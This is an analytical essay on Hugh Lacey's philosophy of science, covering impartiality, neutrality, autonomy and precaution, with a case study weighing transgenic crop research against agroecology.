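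Reis reports that the German philosopher Anke Bueter distinguishes three versions of the value-free ideal, a classification that explains much of this dispute. The strongest version combines impartiality, neutrality and autonomy. The weakest requires only that value judgments not override evidence. Between them is the version she considers current, which allows only evidence and cognitive values to count when scientists evaluate theories. Lacey rejects the strongest version, as Chau insists, but accepts the current one, so Douglas's label is fair by the standard of recent debate. The label doesn't show, however, that Lacey disagrees with other supporters of the current version. They can regard the values behind the choice of research as harmless, whereas Lacey thinks a lack of variety in those values can leave theories badly tested.

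Vacura praises Lacey's rule of impartiality but objects to combining it with strategies. He thinks the notion of a strategy mixes politics into scientific method. He considers the decision whether to study luxury products or technology for the poor a political choice of goals, not a choice of scientific strategy. He would distinguish the influence of social values on the goals of research, its process and the use of its results, and exclude those values from the process. He also thinks Lacey overlooks an ordinary reason for controlling nature, which is that control is usually the only effective way to achieve other things, such as health.

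Vacura's proposal is simpler than Lacey's, and it would be enough if values influenced only scientists' choice of topics. Bueter's main case suggests that values also influence how well scientists can test an answer once they agree on the question.

### Blind spots

Bueter takes her argument from Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan, who had illustrated it with research on pollution:

1. How well the evidence supports a theory depends on which rival theories are available and which data scientists have.
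2. Social values influence which rivals and data there are.
3. Therefore social values affect the evaluation of theories.

Her own case is the hypothesis that hormone replacement therapy protects women from coronary heart disease after the menopause. Medical researchers came to treat this as established although the evidence conflicted. Large epidemiological studies, which compared women who did and didn't take hormones, supported it, but small clinical trials did not.

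Bueter traces the researchers' confidence to two background assumptions, that women's health is determined by biology and that the menopause is a disease. Because of the first, the studies did not record the social position or lifestyle of the women who took hormones. If those women were better off and took more exercise, they might have had healthier hearts anyway, but nobody could test this with the data. The assumption that the menopause is a disease led researchers to exaggerate its bad effects and made treatment seem the natural response. Researchers with feminist values later approached women's health differently, and their findings and alternative hypotheses weakened the older view.

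Reis replies that impartiality allows values to influence which theories and data exist, but forbids using values as criteria for judging theories. He thinks the researchers broke this rule, because the data were insufficient and sexist assumptions filled the gap. He also thinks the case supports Lacey's call for more strategies, because feminist researchers found the mistake by studying women's health in its social context.

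Reis is right that the argument doesn't refute the rule. The conclusion is that values affect evaluation, and they can do so by limiting what scientists have to compare, without being reasons for believing anything. But he diagnoses the case too quickly. Some of the researchers may have thought that biology had already shown hormones to be good for the heart, and relied on consistency with accepted theories, which is a cognitive value. They would then have made an honest judgment from mistaken premises. A scientist can do her best to follow the rule and still fail because she doesn't know that the data are insufficient.

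The case also counts against Vacura's proposal. The earlier researchers and their feminist critics could share the goal of finding out whether hormones prevent heart disease and still disagree about whether to include income and exercise in the data. This is a difference of strategy in Lacey's sense.

### When nobody has developed a rival

The critics in the hormone case eventually produced an alternative. If nobody had developed one under another strategy, it is unclear how anyone could have known whether the rule was met.

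Vacura quotes a version of the impartiality rule from Lacey's 1999 book in which an accepted theory must do better than all its rivals, and some of those rivals must come from different strategies. On that wording, scientists who have no such rivals know that they have not met the rule. But Lacey also says that natural scientists rely almost exclusively on decontextualizing strategies, and that most current research satisfies impartiality. Both claims can be true only if the rivals can come from another decontextualizing strategy rather than a context-sensitive one, as when Newton's theory of planetary motion had to defeat Descartes's. The requirement would then not protect against mistakes caused by what all decontextualizing strategies leave out.

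The 2014 wording requires only that researchers test competing hypotheses. They could conscientiously test every hypothesis they had thought of and still miss the one that mattered.

Lacey saw part of the problem in 1999. He wrote that the absence of rivals does not show that scientists have accepted a theory impartially, because those who might have developed an alternative may have lacked the power to do so. He recommended asking whether researchers have collected enough kinds of data and worked out enough competitors to test the theory seriously. He also advised scientists to look especially hard at their reasons for rejecting other theories when the accepted one suits their own values. This advice is sensible, but scientists who follow it still won't know the content of a theory nobody has formulated. Longino makes a similar point about biological explanations of differences in behaviour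 between the sexes. Supporters of these explanations often say there is no plausible alternative, and she replies that the lack of one now doesn't mean there couldn't be one.

Some methods protect against rival explanations that nobody has thought of. In a randomised trial, chance decides which women receive hormones, so differences in income or exercise tend to even out between the groups whether or not anyone suspects that they matter. A large enough trial could therefore have exposed the mistake about heart disease before anybody proposed a social explanation. Physicists get similar protection from precise predictions of events that nobody has observed, since an unknown rival would have to predict them equally well.

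How much the lack of rival theories matters also depends on the domain. Lacey thinks that decontextualizing strategies can give a comprehensive understanding of phenomena on which human action has no relevant influence, such as the motion of the planets, so scientists have little reason to worry that they lack a social theory of planetary motion. The lack of rivals matters much more in medicine and the study of behaviour, where the factors these strategies leave out may well affect the result. Whether those factors do is an empirical question, and answering it usually requires some research that includes them.

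In those fields, whether scientists can properly hold a claim depends on how broad it is. Good trials could establish whether hormones reduce heart disease in women like the participants, over the period of the trials. They would not establish that medication is the best way to protect those women's hearts if nobody had compared it with changes in their work, income or diet. Scientists who have tested only drugs can say which drug did best, but they can't yet properly hold that nothing else would do better.

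## Applying knowledge, and whether it serves all values evenly

Even if good trials establish that one drug protects the heart better than any other, doctors still don't know whether they ought to prescribe it to everyone over fifty. Lacey calls an application legitimate if people have a legal or ethical right to use it. Legitimacy requires efficacy, meaning that the application reliably does what its users want, but it also depends on who benefits, what harm the application may do and to whom, and whether a better alternative exists.

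### Efficacy and legitimacy

Lacey and Mariconda say that an impartially accepted theory can show that an application is possible, explain why it works and help people improve it. The theory can rarely settle other questions about the application, and more research under the same strategy usually can't either.

Suppose a chemical stops sofas from catching fire. The chemists' theory explains why treated foam doesn't burn, and flame tests confirm it. The theory doesn't show whether the chemical builds up in house dust and harms small children, though toxicologists could find out through another kind of decontextualizing research. It also doesn't show whether poorer families end up with the most heavily treated sofas, or whether smoke alarms would save more lives. Those questions concern how people live, so they need context-sensitive research. Even with complete answers, people would still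 have to make a value judgment about how much risk to children is acceptable in return for protection from fire.

Lacey and Mariconda think that officials and companies often skip this research. They announce, with the authority of science, that an innovation carries no serious risk or has no viable alternative, because these claims agree with what supporters of technological progress already assume. In 1999 Lacey described a typical sign of this, which is answering an allegation of harm by saying that there is no scientific evidence for it, an answer that means little if nobody has looked for any.

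### The response to COVID-19

In the 2023 interview with Peruzzo Júnior, Lacey credits rapid research under decontextualizing strategies with producing reasonably effective coronavirus vaccines, which prevented a great deal of harm. But he thinks the scientific establishment failed to explain clearly at the start how the virus spread, or to give clear guidance on masks and distancing. He thinks this gave people in the United States, where he followed events closely, grounds to doubt the establishment on everything to do with the pandemic.

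Lacey says that guidance on masks and distancing needs both kinds of strategy. A laboratory can measure how many droplets a mask stops, but researchers have to study people in their own circumstances to find out whether they wear masks properly, whether they can afford to stay at home and whose advice they follow.

The case supports Lacey's distinction better than it supports his explanation of the distrust. A vaccine protects few people if most refuse it, so governments needed to know much more than its efficacy. But the virus spreads largely through droplets and air, which decontextualizing research can study, and the early confusion may have come more from haste than from the choice of strategy. Lacey also names other sources of distrust, including economic interests that feared action on climate change and religious groups hostile to a "liberal elite", but he gives no evidence of how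 much each contributed.

### The two clauses of neutrality

Lacey and Mariconda think that cures for diseases serve people of nearly every outlook, while much other knowledge serves only some. Their ideal of neutrality has two clauses:

1. People who hold any value outlook that is viable and has supporters in present democratic societies can, in principle, use some established scientific knowledge or some of its applications.
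2. The body of scientific knowledge as a whole serves all these outlooks more or less evenly, without favouring some at the expense of others.

Neither clause requires every theory to be useful to everyone.

Both clauses differ from the logical point that factual theories entail no value judgments, which people often use to defend the neutrality of science. As Vacura observes, the finding that smoking damages health entails that someone should stop only if that person also values health. Lacey and Mariconda accept the logical point, which they call cognitive neutrality, but deny that it supports neutrality in application. A theory of how to refine oil entails no value judgment, but it is far more useful to an oil company than to people who want to leave the oil in the ground.

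They also say cognitive neutrality follows from impartiality, but this is doubtful. Lacey wrote in 1999 that impartiality does not depend on keeping value-laden terms out of theories, and context-sensitive theories contain such terms. A historian who establishes that a factory's closure caused great suffering has reported a fact, but readers can hardly accept it without thinking that something bad happened. The inference is therefore safer for chemistry than for history, though Lacey's argument about application doesn't depend on it in either case.

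### An invented portfolio

An invented example shows how science can satisfy impartiality and still favour one outlook. A coastal country whose people hold three outlooks pays for ten research projects. Supporters of growth want new products and profits. Supporters of justice want fair shares, local participation and sustainability. Supporters of custom want to preserve the fishing villages and their way of life. Each group scores a result 2 if it is very useful to them, 1 if somewhat useful and 0 if useless.

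| Project (all projects and scores invented) | Growth | Justice | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against a childhood disease | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Storm forecasting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Longer-lasting battery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drug for high blood pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster-growing farmed fish | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonar for large trawlers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots for unloading ships | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep-sea mining equipment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
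| Alloy for ships' engines | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical that keeps fish fresh for export | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **5** | **4** |

The result follows in four steps:

1. The scientists test each claim against its rivals and accept it on data and cognitive values alone, so all ten results satisfy impartiality.
2. None of the results entails a value judgment, so the logical point holds.
3. Every group can use the vaccine, the forecasts and the drug, so the first clause of neutrality holds.
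4. Supporters of growth get nearly four times as much use from the results as supporters of justice, and nearly five times as much as supporters of custom, so the second clause fails.

Nobody cheated or made a mistake. A referee who checked the results one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the unevenness appears only when the results are considered together.

Now suppose the country drops four of the last six projects and funds four others. One team studies how villages share out fishing grounds and whether stocks recover (0 points for growth, 2 for justice, 2 for custom). Another studies why families miss clinic appointments (1, 2, 1). Biologists work with older fishers to test the villages' customary closed seasons (0, 1, 2), and economists and chemists study how a new port affects wages and water (1, 2, 1). If all four projects succeed, the totals become 13 for growth, 12 for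 justice and 10 for custom. If all four fail, the totals are 11, 5 and 4, and supporters of growth have lost something without anyone else gaining.

The scores make usefulness look easier to measure than it is, since nobody can add the usefulness of a vaccine to that of an alloy. They also leave out harm. Supporters of custom would have reason to give a negative score to sonar that helped trawlers empty the villages' fishing grounds, and Lacey's criticism of actual science includes such cases.

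Vacura objects that whether people use results to benefit the richest or the poorest is a political decision, external to science. The objection holds for results a country already has. Its government could, for example, spend the tax on the alloy's profits in the villages. But the government can't use research that nobody has done, such as a study of fishing grounds.

### Inclusiveness and evenhandedness

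Lacey would remedy this unevenness by letting a wider variety of values influence the choice of strategies. In 1999 he called for enough different strategies that people of every viable outlook could find results that matter to them, and for researchers to investigate the full range of side effects.

In *Rehabilitating Neutrality* (2013), Lacey reinterprets the ideal of neutrality as one of "inclusiveness and evenhandedness". He is replying to the philosopher Janet Kourany, whose ideal of socially responsible science requires results to be both cognitively sound and significant in the light of values that people can morally justify. In the imaginary country, Kourany's ideal would require someone to decide which of the three outlooks are morally justified, while Lacey's gives all three a claim on research as long as they are viable. Lacey and Mariconda (2014), in *O modelo da interação entre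 as atividades científicas e os valores*, likewise say that neutrality means inclusion and equity.

Strategic pluralism is meant to bring science as a whole closer to neutrality by increasing the number of viable outlooks that each reinforce, and gain support from, a fruitful strategy. In his 2014 paper on technoscience, Lacey separates what the ideal of neutrality requires now from what can be hoped for in the long run. For now, scientific institutions must actively explore whether fruitful research could serve each viable outlook. The long-run results will show whether the ideal is sustainable, because some outlooks may turn out to have no fruitful strategy. Lacey and Mariconda also accept that a new balance would require compromise, including some limit on how far institutions embody the values of technological progress and the market.

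Lacey finds it ironic that research openly committed to social justice can help restore neutrality. In the imaginary country it does so because supporters of justice began with so little knowledge that served their values. If the country then dropped the battery, the robots and every other project valued by supporters of growth, it would have replaced one favoured outlook with another.

*Ciência, valores, conhecimento tradicional/indígena e diálogo de saberes* extends the idea to traditional and indigenous knowledge. Lacey argues that each body of such knowledge belongs to a way of life and suits the problems that arise in it, and that no single form of knowledge can inform every practice everywhere. He complains that commercially oriented science treats traditional knowledge at most as a source of hypotheses, for instance about medicinal plants, and accepts these hypotheses as knowledge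 only after decontextualizing research has confirmed them. He wants researchers to consider evidence from everyday practice that has held up over time.

This makes inclusiveness more demanding, because people contribute knowledge as well as receive it. Long use is good evidence that a practice works well enough where people follow it, but weaker evidence for their explanation of it, and they may never have compared the practice with anything else. If a traditional remedy failed a fair trial, neutrality would not require anyone to keep treating it as effective.

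### Secrecy

People can't use knowledge that others keep from them, so neutrality also depends on how results circulate. Lacey and Mariconda mention governments that classify research for military purposes and companies that withhold the results of research they pay for. Both practices violate autonomy, and they make impartiality harder to achieve because outsiders can't test the claims.

Secrecy can also distort the public record. Lacey noted in 1999 that researchers may withhold "inconvenient" results, or never do the studies that might produce them. If a company published only its reassuring safety studies, even a scientist who read them all carefully would be misled. In 2023 he gave the example of the dispute over whether the coronavirus reached people through animals or escaped from a Chinese laboratory. He said that institutes funded by the Chinese and American governments had blocked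 open research on the question, and that the unresolved dispute further damaged trust in science.

Some secrecy is plainly justified, as with patients' records or instructions for making a virus more dangerous. Lacey and Mariconda can accept such cases because they allow social values a legitimate role in dissemination. Independent scientists may still be able to check a confidential result under supervision, which would protect impartiality but do less for neutrality.

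### Why autonomy comes second

Lacey and Mariconda divide scientific autonomy into three parts. First, no ethical, political or religious view should settle questions of method or the criteria for judging knowledge. Second, privileged value outlooks should not shape the priorities of science as a whole. Third, scientific institutions should be able to resist outside interference.

Mariconda and Lacey (2001), in *A águia e os estorninhos*, note that lists of outside interference typically include religious, political and ideological opinions. A company can influence research without interfering in this way, by paying for some kinds of work and not others. In the interview with Peruzzo Júnior, Lacey says that autonomy easily turns into scientists choosing to work where funding is plentiful, without much concern for the social value of the results.

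The scientists in the imaginary country might have chosen their ten projects freely. But if their training made such projects seem the obvious choice, protecting their freedom would also protect the bias towards growth. Lacey and Mariconda therefore defend autonomy only as far as it strengthens impartiality and neutrality. A minister who ordered scientists to report that the sonar was harmless would violate the part of autonomy that impartiality requires. Setting up a fund for research on the villages would influence scientists' priorities, but it could make science more neutral.

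Lacey and Mariconda (2012), in *The Eagle And The Starlings*, examine Galileo's defence of scientific autonomy against the Church. They do not find his argument compelling, and they think the legacy of his struggle makes it difficult to say what conditions would make robust autonomy defensible today. One reason may be that the Church's silencing of Galileo is a poor model for the situation of scientists whose funders never forbid anything.

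Vacura objects that Lacey gives up autonomy when it hinders feminist research, and that Lacey justifies this by saying research under decontextualizing strategies isn't autonomous either. Vacura is right that an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody meets it. But Lacey has a better reason for ranking autonomy below the other ideals, which is that a self-governing community may serve only one outlook.

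### The case for precaution

Officials often have to decide about a new technology before anyone can establish how safe it is, so they must endorse claims about risk on incomplete evidence. Lacey thinks they now act as if they followed a rule that it is legitimate to introduce an effective innovation without delay unless standard risk analyses give strong evidence of serious harm that regulation can't control. He concedes that, as far as he knows, nobody has explicitly stated this rule.

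Standard risk analyses mainly estimate the probability of direct, short-term harm through physical, chemical and biochemical mechanisms. Lacey objects that they leave out many conditions of actual use, harms with social causes, and comparisons with alternatives. He thinks that, because of these omissions, such analyses could not have prevented the crises that past innovations contributed to.

He proposes a version of the precautionary principle, for which no standard formulation exists. It applies when current research gives some support to the hypothesis that an innovation could cause serious harm, but doesn't allow people of different outlooks to agree on how likely or how bad the harm would be. In such cases:

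- Officials should act to prevent or reduce the harm, if necessary by postponing the innovation, after weighing the harm that their own action might do.
- Researchers should use any delay to study the risks in actual conditions of use, and the alternatives, under both kinds of strategy.
- If officials approve the innovation, researchers should monitor it over the long term, and officials should be ready to reverse the decision.
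- Representatives of all viable outlooks should settle disputed questions, such as how long to wait, by democratic deliberation.

Lacey treats precaution as part of multi-strategy research, which puts strategic pluralism into practice. He says that working on innovations is ethically irresponsible unless other research examines their risks and alternatives, with enough support to inform decisions about them.

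Lacey's version of the precautionary principle considers the harm that delay can cause, so it avoids the common complaint that precaution would stop everything. A vaccine for a disease that is killing thousands of people a week could go into use early, with close monitoring, while a new cosmetic could wait. The principle is less clear about when it applies. Critics of almost any innovation can find some support for the possibility of serious harm, so most of the hard decisions have to be made through deliberation.

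Lacey's account of how to judge harm also conflicts with his ideal of neutrality. He says that people should judge how serious a harm is by the values of social justice, participation and sustainability. Supporters of growth would want to count lost income as a serious harm too, and under neutrality they seem entitled to argue for that. Lacey's further requirement that all viable outlooks be represented when people rank the values fits the ideal much better.

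### Whether science could serve every outlook evenly

Critics may say that no body of knowledge could satisfy the second clause. Outlooks conflict, so knowledge that helps one group open a mine may hurt another that wants the seabed left alone. Some outlooks have much more use for research than others. "Evenly" is also unclear, since it could mean equal spending, equal usefulness or shares in proportion to the number of supporters.

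Lacey and Mariconda can partly answer this by pointing out that neutrality is a regulative ideal, which guides research even though no one expects to reach it fully. But they add that it can play this role only if empirical investigation shows that science is approaching it, or could do so. If people found that strategic pluralism made no difference, the ideal would lose its point.

Lacey's demand for the present is easier to defend. Institutions can ask whether supporters of a viable outlook lack research that has a reasonable chance of success, and fund it if they do. In the imaginary country, they could notice that nobody had studied the villages, and they would not need to decide whether totals of 13, 12 and 10 were sufficiently even. Funding this research would not end the conflict over the seabed, but both sides could argue with some knowledge of what they stood to gain and lose.

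### Who decides which outlooks are viable

In a 1999 book quoted by Vacura, Lacey calls a value outlook viable if its presuppositions are consistent with the theories that scientists have accepted impartially. An outlook that depends on the biological inferiority of some race fails this test, so it can be excluded without a vote.

The test has two weaknesses. Evidence can exclude an outlook only if someone has investigated its presuppositions, which may not happen when the outlook is dominant. And some repugnant outlooks may contain no false beliefs, since a person can enjoy dominating others without being mistaken about any fact.

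Lacey and Mariconda's later wording also requires an outlook to have supporters in present democratic societies, but some people in those societies want to end democracy. Democratic deliberation doesn't solve the problem either, because Lacey reserves places in it for representatives of viable outlooks, so someone has to judge viability beforehand.

Philosophers now call the question of which values may legitimately influence science the "new demarcation problem". In a 2022 paper that PhilArchive lists as citing *Rehabilitating neutrality*, Frank Cabrera looks for a solution in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. People in that position would have a strong reason to reject any outlook that denied some of them a say. This would exclude the outlook of the person who enjoys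 domination, even though he believes nothing false.

Lacey could adopt a limit of this kind, since he already says that a commitment to participatory democracy fits well with neutrality as he understands it. But the limit is a moral judgment that evidence alone doesn't supply. Adopting it would bring him closer to Kourany than his reply to her suggests, though they would still differ over how much to exclude. Her ideal depends on which values people can morally justify, while his would need to rule out only outlooks that fail the test of evidence or deny other people a part in the decision.

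## Crop research as a test of the account

Lacey has applied his account most fully to farming, where he compares research on transgenic crops with agroecology, the study of farms as ecological and social systems. Genetic engineers make a transgenic crop by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant. Most transgenic crops that farmers grow produce a protein that kills certain insects or survive a herbicide that kills the weeds around them. Lacey and Mariconda make two claims that evidence could refute. They say that research in agroecology is fruitful, and that the main scientific institutions exclude it because it conflicts with the institutions' values, not because it has failed.

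The public dispute over transgenic crops is mostly about safety and hunger. As Lacey (2020) describes it in *A View of Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance*, supporters hold that the crops pose no serious risk that regulators can't manage, and that no other way of farming could feed a growing population. The opponents Lacey sides with reply that the crops have already done harm, and that agroecology offers poor rural people a better way to feed themselves. He admits that some other opponents would reject the crops whatever the evidence. The people he defends, many of them in Brazilian rural movements, accept some biotechnology and want regulators to consider a wider range of research.

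Whether the world could feed itself without transgenic crops is an empirical question, as *Assessing the Value of Transgenic Crops* (2002) points out. According to Lacey's *Há alternativas ao uso dos transgênicos?*, the question is still open, partly because scientists have paid too little attention to agroecology.

### Two ways of studying crops

Lacey's papers describe differences between the two kinds of research on five points:

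| | Research that develops transgenic crops | Agroecology |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | The plant's genes and molecules, and the effects of changing them | The farm, including its soil, crops, wildlife, farmers and community |
| Data | Measurements from laboratories, instruments and field trials | Field measurements, together with farmers' knowledge, practices and aims |
| Measure of success | The plant reliably does what its designers intended, such as surviving a herbicide | The farm achieves a balance, chosen by the farmers, between productivity, sustainability, biodiversity, health and local control |
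| Causes left out | Ownership of seed, market conditions and the social causes of hunger | Few in principle, though agroecologists take their knowledge of genes, minerals and bacteria from other fields |
| Values served | Technological progress, and capital and the market | Social justice, democratic participation and sustainability |

The left-hand column describes only the research that produces the crops. It leaves out other knowledge about them, such as economists' studies of how the crops affect farmers' incomes.

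The measure of success affects what researchers record. Chau's example is the "Three Sisters", a traditional North American planting of maize, beans and squash. The beans climb the maize and add nitrogen to the soil, while the squash keeps down weeds. According to the agronomic work Chau cites, the mixture produces more food than maize alone on the same land, but less maize. A grain trader might therefore consider it a poor crop, while a farming family might consider it a good one. Scientists working on potatoes counted shrivelled tubers as losses until they learned that the farmers had uses for them. In the Mexican state of Tabasco, farmers classed 21 of the wild plants in their maize fields as bad weeds and 20 as good ones, which they kept for food, medicine or the soil.

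These examples show how values influence the selection of data, but they don't show that decontextualizing research can't collect the same data. Any agronomist can weigh beans and squash as well as maize. She needs to ask the farmers which products matter to them, but after that much of the work is ordinary measurement.

The difference is sharper when the causes of a problem are social. Some engineers have developed vitamin-enriched crops to combat diseases of malnutrition. Genetics can explain how rice comes to contain more of a nutrient, but not why a family can't afford vegetables. Lacey objects that the engineers' research ignores the economic arrangements in which the malnutrition arose, and which may persist after the new crop arrives.

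In *A agroecologia*, Lacey (2015) accepts that agroecological farmers can use some products of decontextualizing research, including some biotechnology. But he argues that transgenic crops don't fit agroecology because they require conditions that undermine sustainable farming, such as large single-crop fields and heavy chemical use. Most are also subject to intellectual property rights, which weaken farmers' control over their own work.

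### The rice experiment in Yunnan

In his 2012 paper on technoscience, Lacey uses a field experiment on rice blast, a wind-borne fungal disease, as his example of ecological research. The plant pathologist Youyong Zhu and colleagues published the experiment in *Nature* in 2000 as *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice*. Farmers in Yunnan, China, grew hybrid rice, which yields well and resists blast, and glutinous (sticky) rice, which sells for more but catches the disease easily. Zhu's team wanted to find out whether glutinous rice would stay healthy if most of the plants around it were resistant, since fewer spores would then reach a plant they could infect.

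The farmers planted one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid, without thinning out the hybrid to make room. The trial covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in 1999. The researchers compared these fields with small plots in which each variety grew alone. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reported that interplanting made blast 94% less severe and raised the yield of the glutinous rice by 89%. According to ECHO, a charity that advises small farmers, the participants had stopped using fungicides by the end of the two years.

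The 89% gain applies only to the glutinous rice, compared with glutinous rice grown alone and adjusted for the land it occupied. Most of the rice in each field was hybrid. Zhu's team calculated that farmers would have needed about 1.18 hectares of separate crops to match one hectare of the mixture, which is a substantial gain but much smaller than 89%.

Lacey wrongly says that the two varieties grew in alternate rows, that overall yields were much bigger, and that the susceptible variety was more productive. The last mistake matters for his argument. In his version, a lower-yielding resistant variety protects the high-yielding crops of industrial farming. In fact the high-yielding hybrid protected the local variety, and farmers normally have to buy new hybrid seed every year. The experiment therefore supports combining modern plant breeding with ecological planting.

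Later work confirmed the result in Yunnan. In trials, the same arrangement of rows cut blast on the glutinous rice by more than 90%, and on the hybrid by 30 to 40%. In plot experiments, the protection increased with the proportion of hybrid plants. Some farmers adapted the recommended layout to their own needs, and the method helped revive aromatic varieties that were too vulnerable to grow alone.

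Mixing varieties has helped less with other crops and in other places. ECHO notes that not every pair of rice varieties in the original research controlled blast. Reiss and Drinkwater (2018), in *Cultivar Mixtures*, combined 91 studies of several crops and found that mixing raised yields by only 2.2% on average, with larger gains where disease was severe. Yunnan was close to an ideal case because it had a serious epidemic, a valuable but very susceptible crop, and a strongly resistant variety to plant around it.

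It is also debatable how far the experiment illustrates a context-sensitive strategy. The researchers measured disease and weighed grain, and they explained their results by physical and biological factors, namely spores, resistant plants and the light that reached the taller glutinous variety. The study counts as context-sensitive because Lacey's definition includes the ecological setting, but it didn't need the social categories that, in his view, decontextualizing strategies can't handle. Lacey distinguishes research on ecological principles from research that also aims at social justice.

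The wider project came closer to agroecology as Lacey describes it. In *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001) say that the scientists built on farmers' knowledge and that farmers then spread the method among themselves. The volume also includes a study of how adopting the method affected farmers' incomes. In *Current status and prospects of mixture planting for control of rice blast*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2001) likewise describe the research as participatory.

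### Whether agroecology is fruitful

Whether research in agroecology is fruitful, in Lacey's sense, is a different question from whether agroecological farms produce more food. Researchers could establish beyond doubt that a certain mixture of crops yields less than a single crop, and the research would have succeeded even though the result disappointed farmers. Low yields count mainly against the further claim that agroecology is a better alternative to transgenic farming.

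The evidence on the first question is good. Agroecologists can explain and predict how mixed planting, rotation and natural predators affect pests and soils, and they have tested these effects in many countries. Lacey adds in *A agroecologia* that agroecology helps to secure the food supply of farming communities under certain conditions. He says only further research can show whether it could also feed large cities.

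The evidence on yields is less favourable. Ponisio, M'Gonigle and colleagues (2015), in *Diversification Practices Reduce Organic to Conventional Yield Gap*, combined 115 studies and found that organic yields were about 19% lower on average than conventional ones. The gap shrank to 8 or 9% where the organic farmers grew several crops together or in rotation and the conventional farmers did not. Organic farming differs from agroecology, since an organic farm can grow a single crop on a large field under an exporter's control. But both avoid most synthetic chemicals, so a gap of this size is a reason to doubt that agroecology will match conventional yields everywhere.

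Agroecologists try to balance yield with other goals, and a later study measured more of them. Rasmussen, Grass and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Environmental and Social Benefits from Diversified Agriculture*, pooled 24 studies covering 2,655 farms in 11 countries and looked at well-being and food security as well as yields and biodiversity. Diversified farming tended to benefit both people and the environment, and farms that combined several methods, such as mixing crops, keeping livestock and conserving soil, did better than farms that used only one.

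This is the strongest evidence for Lacey's first claim, but most of the studies observed farms as they were, so successful farmers may have been more willing or able to diversify. A ministry can conclude from the averages that diversification is worth supporting, but a particular village can't learn from them which crops to mix. Lacey thinks local knowledge is essential for that.

### What transgenic crops have achieved

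Supporters of transgenic crops also have good evidence. Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, combined 147 studies. On average, farmers who adopted the crops used 37% less chemical pesticide, harvested 22% more and earned 68% more profit. The gains in yield and profit were larger in developing countries than in rich ones. Pesticide use fell with insect-resistant crops but showed no clear reduction with herbicide-tolerant ones.

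National figures are less striking. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no sign that these crops had made American yields grow faster. The two findings are compatible because insect resistance helps most where insects do a lot of damage and farmers have few other ways to control them, as is common in poorer countries.

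Most of these studies compare transgenic varieties with conventional ones under similar kinds of farming. They are good evidence that transgenic crops work and are often profitable, which Lacey mostly doesn't dispute, but they don't test the claim that there is no alternative to them. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare transgenic farming with well-supported agroecological farming over many years, and measure food security and soil as well as yield.

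Public bodies have also developed transgenic crops for poor farmers, which complicates Lacey's picture of who benefits. A government institute in Bangladesh released an insect-resistant aubergine with seed that farmers can save. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021), in *The Impacts of GM Foods*, reported a randomised trial of it across villages. Farmers who grew it harvested about 50% more than those who grew the ordinary version and spent over a third less on pesticides.

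"Golden rice", which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, is the best-known crop of this type. Chau repeats an objection from 2004 that a child would have to eat two pounds of it a day. That applied to the first version, and in 2005 its developers announced another with up to 23 times as much of the substance. Chau's stronger objection is that in some of the regions concerned, fields of a single crop had displaced vegetables rich in vitamin A, so restoring the vegetables might also solve the problem. Only comparing the two remedies in the same places could show which works better.

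Lacey makes two kinds of complaint about safety, and they need different remedies. He says that companies carry out or pay for most of the studies that regulators consider, keep the results confidential, and often refuse independent scientists the seed needed to repeat the work. Regulators then presume that a transgenic food is much like its ordinary counterpart unless someone shows otherwise. These are failures even by the standards of decontextualizing research, and open laboratory studies could correct them. His other complaint, that regulators ignore harms such as the displacement of small farmers, does require context-sensitive research.

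Lacey concedes that independent studies have found no compelling evidence that the crops are dangerous, but says there have been few such studies. The National Academies committee examined a large body of research and found no substantiated evidence that the foods on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Lacey is right that this does not settle the social questions, but on health it makes it hard to defend his charge that scientists endorsed the crops without adequate evidence.

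### Combining the two approaches

*Hungry for innovation*, a chapter by Quist, Heinemann and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, treats transgenic crops and agroecology as two paths of innovation that lead to different farming systems. According to the chapter, transgenic crops suit highly productive farms that grow a single crop with many purchased inputs. Farmers who choose such a system may find it hard to return to agroecology, since they may lose the varieties, skills and soil it needs.

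Some farmers already combine elements of both. DiLeo (2010) describes fields in which farmers plant rows of ordinary maize among insect-resistant maize. The ordinary rows sustain insects that the insect-resistant maize's protein can still kill. These breed with any insects that have become resistant, which slows the spread of resistance. Farmers lose some yield in the ordinary rows, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the seed company's contract require them to plant. DiLeo cites the Yunnan experiment in the same post. In both cases farmers protect a crop by choosing what to grow beside it, and in the maize fields they apply this ecological reasoning to a transgenic crop.

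Farmers can also combine variety mixtures with any other method of controlling disease, as the American Phytopathological Society observes in its teaching material. Biologically, one of the varieties could be transgenic.

Lacey's reasons for excluding transgenic crops from agroecology therefore apply to particular crops and forms of ownership, not to genetic engineering as such. The Bangladeshi aubergine does not need large fields of one crop, it reduces spraying, and farmers can save its seed. In his 2020 paper, Lacey allows that transgenic crops could have a role alongside other methods under certain conditions. Agroecologists might still prefer to control the same insects by other means, but they would need evidence that those means work as well. The disagreement would then be about which method suits a place best, and research could help to settle it.

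### Why one approach gets more support

Lacey and Mariconda's second claim requires evidence that agroecology receives little support and that poor results are not the reason. Vanloqueren and Baret (2009) address both points in *How Agricultural Research Systems Shape a Technological Regime That Develops Genetic Engineering but Locks Out Agroecological Innovations*. They examined research policy, the influence of private companies, and how scientists train, specialise and publish. They concluded that these factors together favour genetic engineering, whatever the merits of the alternatives. For example, a geneticist can often publish work done in a single laboratory, while a study of a whole farm takes years and several disciplines.

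Their explanation supports Lacey only in part. It implies that agroecology can lose out without having failed, but also that this can happen even if nobody values control for its own sake. Once universities have bought equipment and trained specialists for one kind of research, continuing with it is cheaper than starting again.

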